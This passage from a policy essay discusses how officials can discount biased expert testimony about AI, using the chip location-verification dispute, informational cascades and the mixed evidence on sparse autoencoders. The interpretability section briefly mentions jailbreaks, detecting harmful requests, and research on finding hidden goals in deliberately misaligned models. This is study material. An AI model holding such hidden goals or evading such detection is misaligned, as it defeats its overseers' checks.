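The usual signs of poor research did not explain this gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others at randomly assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. An official who checked each study against a standard list of flaws would have missed the problem. A sponsor can influence results in ways these lists don't cover, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. Some of the gap may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they expect to succeed.

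In a smaller group of papers, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results 0.83 times as often as those of independent studies did. This suggests that a regulator should read the measurements in a company's submission before the summary, and give the measurements more weight.

The effect may differ in size for AI claims. A drug trial has a protocol and a measured outcome, which limit how much a sponsor can skew the result. A prediction that engineers will never build a safeguard has neither, so the speaker's incentives can probably skew it more.

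### Why disclosure is not enough

Governments often require experts to declare conflicts of interest. This helps only if listeners discount the advice by the right amount. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this by asking people to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely and suggest a figure. The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers when the estimator was accurate and others when the estimator guessed high, and they told only some estimators that their adviser gained from high guesses.

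Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and estimators then guessed about $14. When advisers had a hidden conflict of interest, they suggested about $20 and estimators guessed about $17. When the experimenters disclosed the conflict, advisers suggested about $24 and estimators guessed about $18. Estimators subtracted about $6 from the advice after a disclosure instead of about $3, which was too little to offset the advisers' extra $4 of exaggeration.

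Cain and colleagues gave two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and they may feel that biased advice is acceptable once the listener has been warned. Their later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A regulator could copy this by commissioning a disinterested estimate and reading it alongside the company's.

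These encounters were short and involved small sums, and the advisers had no reputation to protect. Companies deal with the same regulator for years, which should restrain them somewhat. But an official can't work out from a register of interests how much to discount a claim, and people seem to discount too little.

### The dispute over chip location checks

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules by sending chips through other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

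In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. Representative Bill Foster and three colleagues introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains the method that many supporters prefer. A trusted "landmark" server sends a signal, or ping, to a chip, which replies. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look as if it could be farther away, which is suspicious. Several landmarks can show roughly which country the chip is in.

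The cost estimates were low. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported research suggesting that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It thought the work might take as little as six months, about as long as the original bill allowed. Critics of that deadline replied that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. They disagreed partly because they were describing different work, since a software update doesn't require a new chip.

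Nvidia had reasons besides engineering cost to resist making chips that report their location. Foreign customers might distrust such chips and buy from a Chinese rival instead. So the company had a stake in whether lawmakers thought location checks were feasible, even if they were cheap to build.

#### What the bill says

The bill would require less than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. The version in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from August of that year, would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to require some means of checking where each exported chip is. The method would have to use technology that is already "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. It could be software, firmware (software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure. The draft lists regular on-site audits, certifications by American companies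 that keep control of the chips, and pings from landmark servers. It explicitly does not require the Secretary to mandate hardware-based location checks or a kill switch for disabling chips remotely.

The draft also separates what companies can do now from what they might do later. Within two years, the Secretary would have to study possible improvements, including their feasibility, cost and effect on performance, and how easily smugglers could defeat them. If the study identified improvements, the Secretary would then have up to two more years to require them.

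The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its central requirement, a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". The revised bill too counts audits as one option and, on Rehman's reading, leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could move incriminating items elsewhere before the auditors arrived. If so, companies could easily comply with a law that might not catch anyone.

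#### "Potentially infeasible"

On 3 March 2026, the chip industry's trade body, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objected to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". It called the proposed features complex, costly and unproven, and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips.

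The word "potentially" makes the claim hard to refute. Even a working system would not contradict it, because the system could still have looked infeasible before somebody built it. The complaint that the features were untested was more specific, and officials could check it by asking who had run a trial. Transformer had already reported a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips, though that is far from a worldwide system.

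On 12 November 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published an interview with Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the safeguards. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

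Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports one lawmaker's account of private conversations. Foster says Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster also has an incentive to say tracking is feasible, since his bill is easier to pass if companies can comply with it. He may have reported the conversations accurately or mistaken a casual remark for a firm commitment.

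On the invented figures above, an admission by the firm has a likelihood ratio of 4, so by Bayes' rule it would raise an official's belief in feasibility from 50% to 80%. Suppose the official has only a lawmaker's report of the admission. The lawmaker would always pass on a real admission, but has a 10% chance of reporting one that the firm never made. If the safeguard is feasible, the official hears the report with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28. If it is infeasible, the probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145. The ratio falls to about 1.9, so belief rises to only 66%. Because real admissions are rare, even a small chance of a mistaken report weakens the evidence a great deal. A written statement from the firm would remove most of the doubt about whether it made the admission.

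Foster's account has some support. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had acknowledged it would be technically feasible to develop a system that transmits limited data, including location. The CAIS Action Fund also says Nvidia agrees it can implement location checks in software, though the group campaigns for the bill. Neither source independently confirms what Foster heard, but they make it less likely that he misunderstood entirely.

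#### Are the two statements about the same mechanism?

If Nvidia privately said "of course we can do this" while its trade body publicly said "potentially infeasible", a regulator can conclude that one of the statements was untrue only if both were about the same thing.

If the association meant new circuits when it referred to "on-chip mechanisms", it was objecting to something Huizenga's draft expressly did not require. It may have been responding to the original bills, since it cited them by number before the committee passed its revised version, and AI Frontiers quotes the Senate bill as requiring a verification mechanism "on" export-controlled chips. If it also meant firmware that runs on existing chips, its objection covers the ping method and conflicts much more directly with Foster's account.

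It is also unclear what Foster meant by "this". The published accounts say that the conversations were about technical safeguards, but not which ones, on which chips, or how hard they would be to defeat. Without contradicting itself, Nvidia could say that its chips can report their location when the owner cooperates and also doubt that any method would stop a determined smuggler. The association also represents many companies, and a safeguard that is easy for Nvidia might be hard for a smaller chip designer.

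So the two statements don't prove that anyone lied. But a regulator could have resolved most of the ambiguity early by asking each speaker in writing whether Nvidia's current chips could answer pings from a landmark server after a firmware update, and by what date.

#### An outside assessment

By then, a more or less disinterested estimate was available. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by a research centre at Georgetown University, compared several methods by how accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable they were. It judged that a central ping system backed by physical inspections was the best option and was feasible at a "non-trivial" cost. The system would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive.

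CSET also found significant shortcomings that it thought had received too little attention. It recommended letting companies choose their own methods at first and then, after a testing period, either requiring the best ones or keeping the flexible approach. And it wanted a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

This assessment partly supports both sides. The safeguard is feasible in that companies could deploy it at an acceptable cost, but nobody has shown that it would withstand well-funded smugglers. An official who had dismissed the trade body's statement entirely would have missed the second point.

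#### Events to December 2026

Nvidia's incentives changed in November. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over chip smuggling. He was soon reinstated. On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to face questions from Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

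A month earlier, *MIT Technology Review* had asked Nvidia whether the tool could prevent smuggling. According to Bot Mutiny, the company declined to answer directly and said that governments and media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products. That claim is about whether the safeguard is needed, not whether it is feasible. It is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate of diverted computing power, which is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of China's total.

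When Nvidia made its November announcement, Congress was angry about smuggling, so the company now stood to gain from appearing able to track its chips. An official should therefore give little weight to Nvidia's confidence in the tool and much more to its figure of 100,000 chips, which auditors can check. If the figure is right, location reporting works on a large scale when customers cooperate. It is weaker evidence about customers who don't, though a chip that stops reporting could at least prompt an inspection.

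On 3 December, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). When asked about smuggling, he said he believed that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of repeatedly lying to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). He may have lied, or he may have believed what suited his company. The difference matters in a legal inquiry, but an official deciding how far to trust Nvidia's next reassurance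 can apply much the same discount either way.

The bill's prospects improved at the same time. It was one of three chip measures that lawmakers wanted to attach to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. On 5 December, McGuire (2026) wrote in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Congress was likely to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year.

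### The "black box" claim

When a rule responds to an unsolved problem, a company that opposes the rule gains by saying the problem is solved. Industry therefore doesn't always have an incentive to exaggerate difficulty, though the chip dispute might suggest that it does.

Researchers often call large language models black boxes because nobody can fully explain how they arrive at a particular output. Supporters of safety rules cite this as a reason for caution. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs many AI companies, said in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into these models that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue".

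The firm's claim was false. Researchers had explained some of the internal workings of some models, but nobody could fully explain how a large one reached its answers. The firm later disavowed the claim. The committee had received a false assurance from a source with money at stake, whether the firm had been careless or had set out to mislead.

This case is clearer than the one about chips, because the claim was in writing and the speaker withdrew it. In the chip case, the public and private statements may have concerned different mechanisms, and one of them reached the public through a third person. The retraction is better evidence than the original claim, because the firm lost some credibility by retracting and gained little. But it came too late to help anyone who had relied on the evidence when the firm submitted it.

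A committee with no technical staff could still have caught the mistake. It could have asked the firm which method had solved the problem and for which models, then checked the answer with two or three researchers who study how models work and have no financial stake in the firm. The claim was so broad that one large model nobody could explain would have refuted it.

Before discounting a claim, an official can first work out which answer would benefit the speaker. An official who discounts only claims that a measure is infeasible would miss cases where the speaker benefits from calling it feasible. The answer that benefits a company can differ between two rules, and for Nvidia it changed within a month.

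### Two objections

Critics of this kind of discounting rightly point out that a speaker's interest in a claim doesn't make it false. The discount applies only to what an official has to take on trust. Once independent experts have checked a proof, or outsiders have repeated a test, the official can ignore who employs the author. When the trade body said that location checks were untested, for example, its motives mattered much less than whether anyone had tested them.

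The objection also raises a real problem, which is that the people with the largest stake often know the most. Nvidia's engineers surely understand its chips better than CSET does, and a regulator who refused to hear from them would lose information that nobody else has. It is better to ask them for things that are useful whatever their motives, such as designs, test results and a list of what would have to change for the measure to be feasible.

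A second objection is that everyone has interests, so discounting claims for them only favours whichever side hides them better. Companies that already have expensive safety teams may gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and so might overstate how easy a safeguard is. Safety groups depend on donors, who may give more when a danger seems both grave and preventable, and academics need grants. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a report by ASF and GeoComply, argues for location checks on chips, and GeoComply sells location-checking technology.

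Campaigners can still be right about details. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill doesn't require kill switches, and Huizenga's draft of the bill confirms this. Anyone can check the text, so the group's motives don't matter on that point. Regulators should give less weight to its claim that ping-based checks are "proven technology", because a layperson can't verify that as easily.

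Everyone has interests, but not all interests distort testimony equally. An official can use Bayes' rule to account for the differences without sorting people into the honest and the corrupt. If a campaign group says "feasible" 95% of the time when a measure is feasible and 80% of the time when it isn't, its testimony exactly cancels the firm's "infeasible", and the official is back at even odds. The ratio between those two rates may be several times larger for a researcher who would get the same grant whatever the answer. Regulators who choose members for drug committees and climate panels also have to judge how much each candidate's interests distort their testimony.

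Testimony is especially useful when people with opposed interests agree. If a chip company and a campaign group both say that existing chips can answer a ping, or both admit that a smuggler could block the signal, at least one of them is not simply saying what suits it. Officials can look for such agreement in consultation responses, where each side tends to concede a few points, and then spend their limited testing budget on what is still in dispute.

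### What insiders risk by speaking

Employees can make some of the most valuable statements against interest, because they know what a company has built and may face serious consequences for contradicting it. In October 2026, for example, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information.

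The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

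Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company may have good reasons to protect confidential information, and dismissed employees have an interest in defending their reputations. But other employees may become more cautious either way, because three colleagues lost their jobs after a disagreement about contact with an outside evaluator.

Because of that caution, an official can infer less from silence. Suppose a company says that a safeguard is infeasible, and no employee contradicts it. If employees felt safe, there might be a 50% chance that one of them would expose a false claim, and none would contradict a true one. Silence would then be twice as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, and would raise an official's belief in the claim from 50% to 67%. If fear cut the chance of exposure to 10%, silence would be only about 1.1 times as likely, and belief would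 rise only to 53%.

If a regulator gives employees a confidential way to report false claims and protects those who use it, their silence about a claim becomes better evidence that the claim is true. The regulator would still need to check what employees report, because the same protections make it safer for someone with a grudge to make a false accusation.

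## When agreement among researchers reflects fashion

Experts with no money at stake and no employer to fear can still mislead a regulator if they have all picked up the same belief from one another. Agreement reflects fashion when it comes from researchers following one another rather than from separate evidence. Consensus is warranted when many researchers test a claim in their own ways or try hard to find fault with one another's tests. A regulator can't use a survey to distinguish the two, because 90% of a field may endorse a method in either case.

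Officials can reduce financial bias by asking someone who gains nothing from the answer. This doesn't work for fashion, because an independent academic can pick up a fashionable belief as easily as a company engineer, and a declaration of interests won't reveal it. Researchers may believe that a safeguard works because a famous laboratory is building it, or that an approach is hopeless because nobody they admire works on it.

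### How a cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how a whole group can be wrong even when it is sensible for each person to follow others. In an informational cascade, each person does best by copying those who went before, whatever their own evidence suggests.

Suppose three researchers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, decide in turn whether to adopt a new safety method that has a 50% chance of working. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can see each other's decisions but not the test results, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

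Ana's test is positive, so she adopts the method. Ben can infer her result from her decision. He will adopt the method if his own test is positive, and toss a coin if it is negative. He adopts it too. Chloe's test is negative, but she has to weigh it against what Ana and Ben did:

- If the method works, Ana adopts it with probability 0.7, and Ben then does so with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The chance that both adopt it is 0.595.
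- If it doesn't work, the two probabilities are 0.3 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the chance that both adopt it is 0.195.

The likelihood ratio is 0.595/0.195, or about 3.05. Chloe's negative test has a ratio of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.31 to 1, so she should still think there is a 57% chance that the method works, and she adopts it despite her own test result. Ben's test may also have been negative. If so, all three researchers now use a method that failed two of their three tests.

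Chloe would have adopted the method whatever her test showed, so the next researcher learns nothing from her decision. That researcher and everyone who follows are in the same position. An official who sees forty adopters should put the chance that the method works at about 75%, the same as after seeing only the first two.

With tests of this accuracy, a large group ends up in the wrong cascade about a quarter of the time. But cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that, with no public evidence, 1,000 people whose tests are 75% accurate settle on the right answer 81% of the time. One additional public test result of the same quality raises this to 86% on average, and ten raise it to 98%. A regulator that pays for a few public tests of a popular method may therefore learn more than one that surveys hundreds of its users.

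Real researchers publish their data and reasons as well as their choices, which makes a lasting cascade less likely, but few have time to check most of what they rely on. Medicine had similar trouble with tonsillectomy, which doctors performed more or less routinely on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In 1938 some English regions had half the national rate and others had three times the rate, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion.

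### Do followers add anything?

Goldman reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a second expert's agreement should add to the first's. Imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from them. In general, the second expert's agreement has a likelihood ratio of

P(second agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is true) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is false)

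Ben's ratio is 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3, so he adds a little to Ana's testimony. Chloe's ratio is 1, so she adds nothing. An expert can draw on colleagues' work and still add weight. Someone who studies a colleague's reasons, looks for missed flaws and then agrees gives a novice extra evidence, because they might have caught a mistake.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule. He argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. Coady thinks research on information cascades captures what is true in the principle, and he offers a qualified defence of counting experts.

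Researchers who accept a colleague's claim without checking it can still add evidence for it. Suppose ten engineers each examine a colleague's past work and decide to trust her judgement. Even if none of them checks her latest claim, their trust is evidence that she is reliable, which makes the claim more credible. If they trust her only because she is famous, their support adds little. An official should therefore ask followers why they trust the person they follow.

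### How many opinions are there really?

Most experts fall somewhere between clones and strangers. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent opinions that a group is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of experts and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one expert's mistake makes another's no more likely and 1 if they all make the same mistakes.

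The formula comes from averaging estimates. If each expert's error has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average of *n* estimates has variance σ²/*n*. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation *r*, the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, the same as for a smaller number of independent experts.

| Experts | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
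| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

An official choosing a panel gains more from varied experts than from a larger number of them. Forty experts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three independent ones, and adding more of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Ten experts with a correlation of only 0.05 would be worth nearly seven.

The formula is only a rough guide when experts answer yes or no, and nobody can measure *r* for a new question. But an official can find out whether experts trained in the same few laboratories, use the same data or cite the same few results. The correlation that matters is between the experts' errors, so agreement alone doesn't show that they lack independence, since they may agree because they are all right.

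### Three verdicts on AI

By 1964, the US government agencies funding machine translation research were worried about its slow progress, so they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess it. The committee encountered "many strongly held but often conflicting opinions" about the field's promise (ALPAC, 1966). It concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of a useful system. It recommended building tools to help human translators instead.

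The committee was largely right about the systems of its day, and translators now rely on software aids. But it held machine translation to a high standard. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) described its doubt that machines could match human translators, whereas some government readers had been content with rough translations that arrived quickly. *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008) points out that it is easy to forget the report's more positive message about studying language with computers.

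People soon took a finding that nobody knew how to do machine translation to mean that nobody ever would. Hutchins (1996) wrote in *ALPAC* that the public and other scientists concluded it was hopeless, and that for years an interest in it was "almost shameful". He wrote that substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years, though in his history of the field, *Machine Translation*, most funding stops for only a decade. Researchers revived the field in the 1980s with new approaches, and free software now translates between more than a hundred languages. The shame had made the belief harder to correct, because people are less likely to test an idea if they expect ridicule for doing so.

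Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside AI, to judge the field. In his 1973 report, he argued that methods which worked on small puzzles would fail on realistic problems because the possibilities multiply too fast. For example, if a program has ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the work on general-purpose robots that was meant to connect them. British AI funding fell sharply and recovered only in the 1980s.

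Lighthill was right that the obstacle was real and that researchers had promised too much, but he expected too little from general-purpose AI in the long run. Later systems learned from data which possibilities to ignore. As an outsider, he had no loyalty to the field's favourite methods, but this did not help him judge whether an obstacle was permanent.

Neural networks, on which today's language models are built, fell out of favour at about the same time. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single trainable layer cannot perform some simple tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The proof was correct, but it did not cover networks with more layers, which can do this easily. Many researchers nevertheless treated it as if it ruled out the whole approach. Interest returned in the 1980s, after researchers popularised a way to train several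 layers, but later faded again. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The sceptics had been partly right until then, since large networks needed more data and computing power than anyone had.

Historians retell these three cases because the unpopular idea won. Many other unpopular ideas were neglected for good reason, and few people write about them. So the cases show that a field can dismiss an approach too early, but not how often it does.

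### Sparse autoencoders

A regulator might want developers to check a model for dangerous intentions before releasing it. One way would be to read the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. This is difficult because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller system that tries to separate them. It learns a large set of "features" and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them:

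activation ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a direction that should correspond to one concept, and each *z* is the strength of that concept in the text. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once.

Sparse autoencoders produced striking early results. Anthropic used one to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, then turned that feature up to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer. The wider effort to understand how models work internally grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, amid what the interviewer Robert Wiblin called "enormous hype". But the evidence that sparse autoencoders were useful was thin. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, noted that the promising studies each examined a single example, and that some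 compared the method with weak alternatives.

#### The negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of sparse autoencoders and linear probes on a practical task, detecting users who wanted a model to do something harmful. Linear probes are simple classifiers that researchers train directly on a model's activations using labelled examples. The team also tested both methods on new "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The probes were nearly perfect. A detector using about 20 of the autoencoder's features handled familiar data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, where the team had expected it to excel. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

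The team decided to give this research lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They had put a great deal of work into the method themselves, so saying this went against their own interest. Kantamneni and colleagues also reported results against their own interest. They tested the method on 113 classification tasks and found no advantage over simple alternatives. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win" but were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a stronger method for comparison.

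These two results are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But a separate team, Wu and colleagues, tested 500 concepts and also found that simpler methods were better at detecting a concept and at steering a model towards it.

Later work raised doubts about the measurements that had encouraged the field. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normal autoencoders with versions whose key parts were kept at or near their random starting values. If the standard scores measured real learning, the partly random versions should have done much worse. They scored about the same: 0.87 against 0.90 for the interpretability of their features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model. High scores are therefore weak evidence of success, though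 the result doesn't prove that normal autoencoders learn nothing, because the partly random versions could still train their other parts.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on two of six standard quality measures could get worse as an autoencoder received more training. When the competing designs were similar, the winner on several measures changed with the random starting point. Researchers usually build on whichever design won the last comparison, so if it won by chance, they inherit the mistake.

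#### What survived

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the autoencoders' failures concern tasks where researchers already know which concept they want to find or change. They think autoencoders are much better at finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as the themes in headlines that attract readers. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, takes a similar view. It admits "significant tactical errors" in the team's earlier work, chiefly judging progress by how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations instead of by performance on useful tasks, but it calls autoencoders a powerful tool for unexpected discoveries.

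Even that claim has a mixed record. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents, but the team's own new tool, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, did. The team had an interest in its tool doing well, and in earlier work agents had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the misaligned model. A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse autoencoders as valuable for studying safety behaviour, but noted that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many irrelevant to safety.

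The evidence now supports using sparse autoencoders to find leads, but not relying on them to detect a known danger when a simple probe is available. If a regulator had required developers to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders in 2024, when enthusiasm was at its height, the rule would have committed developers to the worse detector. Officials should be equally careful about the later turn against sparse autoencoders, since researchers who stopped working on them because Google DeepMind did are not separate evidence against them.

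### Signs a non-expert can look for

An official can learn a lot by asking what the simplest alternative to a method was and how well it did. Officials don't need to understand sparse autoencoders to see that a simple classifier outperformed them. If a method's promoters have never made such a comparison, their enthusiasm deserves little weight, even if many other researchers share it.

Knowing who produced the good results also helps. A researcher who has built a career on a method has a stake in it even without a financial interest, and officials can discount for that stake as they would for a financial one.

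Several kinds of evidence for a method may be less independent than they seem. Sparse autoencoders scored well on accuracy, interpretability, detection and editing, but partly random systems did nearly as well on all four. Chanin found that different measures agreed moderately on how to rank autoencoders that were very different (a correlation of 0.44) and hardly at all on how to rank similar ones (0.08). An official can ask whether a single mistake, such as a flawed dataset, could have produced all the favourable results. Success on a practical task that the method's designers did not choose is better evidence than another score from the same set of tests.

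Finally, an official can look at how supporters respond to critics. Peng and colleagues described the negative results in detail and narrowed their claim to fit them. Supporters who only repeated that the method was promising would have failed Anderson's test for responsible experts.

### When researchers agree because a method works

Researchers also converge on methods because the methods work, and an official who dismissed every popular method as a fad would be wrong most of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that most people who believe the earth is round have never examined the evidence. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, a large group ends up adopting a method about 75% of the time if it works and 25% if it doesn't. Widespread adoption is therefore useful evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 3, but that ratio doesn't grow with the size of the group.

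Agreement is much stronger evidence if people keep finding out whether the method works after they adopt it. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the new corn tasted worse. If most growers had still been planting it after several harvests, an outsider could have trusted their judgement.

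Companies that use a spam filter soon hear about its mistakes, so its continued popularity is good evidence that it works. But a tool for detecting hidden intentions in a model may run for years without anyone learning what it missed. When researchers agree that such a tool works, officials should ask for deliberate tests, such as planting a hidden goal in a model and seeing whether investigators who don't know about it can find it.

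## How well experts foresee what technology can do

Experts may be far too sure of an answer even when they have no stake in it and worked it out alone. When an engineer says there is a 95% chance that nobody will build a safeguard within five years, an official needs to know how often such forecasts come true. Researchers have scored many forecasts about energy and AI, but most were about what machines can do, with very few about whether people can make them safe.

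### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The trouble with overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) separated three errors that researchers had all been calling overconfidence. People may overrate their own performance, like an engineer who thinks she has fixed eight of ten flaws when she has fixed five. They may overrate their rank, believing they are better than most of their colleagues. Or they may give ranges that are too narrow, like an engineer who is 90% sure a project will take two to three years when similar projects have taken from one to ten.

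On difficult tasks, people tend to overrate their own performance but underrate how well they did compared with others. On easy tasks, they tend to do the opposite. An expert who is modest about her standing among colleagues may therefore still promise too much on a hard problem. A third error is to give estimates with too narrow a range, which Moore and Healy found was the most persistent of the three. This error also matters most to a regulator, who has to set a deadline or a cost limit somewhere within the range.

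### How to score a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If an expert is well calibrated, events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose an engineer forecasts whether four safeguards will be ready by a deadline.

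| Safeguard | Forecast that it will be ready | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image watermark | 90% | Ready | 0.01 |
| Text detector | 80% | Ready | 0.04 |
| Chip location check | 70% | Not ready | 0.49 |
| Theft-proof model | 20% | Not ready | 0.04 |

The engineer's average squared error, or Brier score, is 0.145. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the engineer had given the location check 99%, her score would have been 0.27, worse than answering 50% every time. Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, because anyone who gives rare disasters a 2% chance will score almost perfectly until one happens.

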